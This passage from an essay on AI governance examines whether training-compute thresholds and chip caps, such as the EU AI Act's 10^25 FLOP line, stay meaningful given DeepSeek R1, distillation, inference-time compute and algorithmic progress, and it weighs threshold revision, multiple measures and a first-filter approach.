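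The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a well-known example in January 2025 with its R1 model, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With those parameters, the Commission's approximation gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

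The further training that produced R1 added only a small fraction of this, so the total was about a third of the EU threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons also describes DeepSeek as changing how relevant the threshold is.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, weakens the count further. Under the European Commission guidelines, the developer generally counts the computation that generated private training data but need not count the computation that trained the original model. Suppose training the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the data took 10^23 and training the new model took 2 × 10^24. The new model's total is 2.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold, even though the model benefits from the much larger run. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, explicitly covered models distilled from large ones, but the final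 definition does not.

Developers can also improve results after training by using more computation, which the training count does not include. For example, a model can write a hundred solutions to a problem and a checking program can pick the best. The January 2026 chip rule reflects the growing importance of inference, the use of trained models. It sets a limit on memory speed as well as total processing performance (TPP), and requires buyers to control remote access for inference as well as for training.

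This objection is stronger against a threshold on training than against a cap on chips. A cap covers training and inference alike, because both need chips. But it cannot prevent better algorithms from making each chip more useful.

### Would revising the numbers help?

One response is to revise the measure regularly. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Recital 111, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, also calls for adjusting the threshold over time. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

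Revising the weights could account for differences between chips but not for general progress in algorithms. When the Parties to the ozone treaty lowered methyl bromide's ODP in 1995, its permitted tonnage did not change, because the baseline fell too. If every operation became twice as useful, doubling the weight of all chips would likewise not change the number of operations permitted under a limit set as a percentage of past use, so governments would have to lower the limit itself.

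To offset a yearly doubling in algorithmic efficiency, an allocation of 790 million TPP would have to fall to 395 million after one year and about 198 million after two. A country already at its limit would by then have to switch off three quarters of its chips. An adjustment procedure like the ozone treaty's could make such cuts legally possible without ratification, but it would not make governments willing to vote for them. Governments would also need to agree on an estimate of algorithmic progress, and AI capability has no standard unit comparable to the ozone loss from a kilogram of CFC-11.

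A legislature has to decide whether a computing threshold should cover dangerous models or only the largest ones before it can revise the figure sensibly. If the aim is to cover models with a dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as better algorithms make that capability available with less computation. Under SB 53, however, California's Department of Technology is meant to keep its definition focused on models at the frontier of development, which favours a higher threshold as the largest training runs grow.

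### Several measures, or only a first filter

Another reply is to use several measures together. Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the Commission consider a model's parameters, training data, computation and types of input and output. The Commission can therefore place a model like R1 in the high-risk class even if its training stayed below 10^25 FLOP. California and New York combine computation with revenue, although revenue indicates who can afford to comply rather than which models are dangerous.

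It is hard to base a single cap on several measures, because regulators cannot add parameters, data and FLOP into a meaningful total. They could instead limit each measure separately, as the Montreal Protocol did when it limited HFCs by their warming effect rather than their ozone depletion. For chips, a country might have one allocation for total processing performance (TPP) and another for memory speed. Flaws in either measure would then be harder to exploit, but countries would have less freedom to choose the cheapest mix of chips.

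The third reply is to use computation only as a first filter to decide which developers must undergo closer examination, and to let later evidence correct any mistakes. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities but prefers it for now, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can do so before there is a finished model to test. A developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

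This is a good defence of thresholds, provided that regulators do look for dangerous models below them, but a much weaker defence of caps. If a country may install at most 790 million TPP, that cap applies whether its chips train dangerous models or forecast the weather, and testing a model later cannot show that the cap was the right size.
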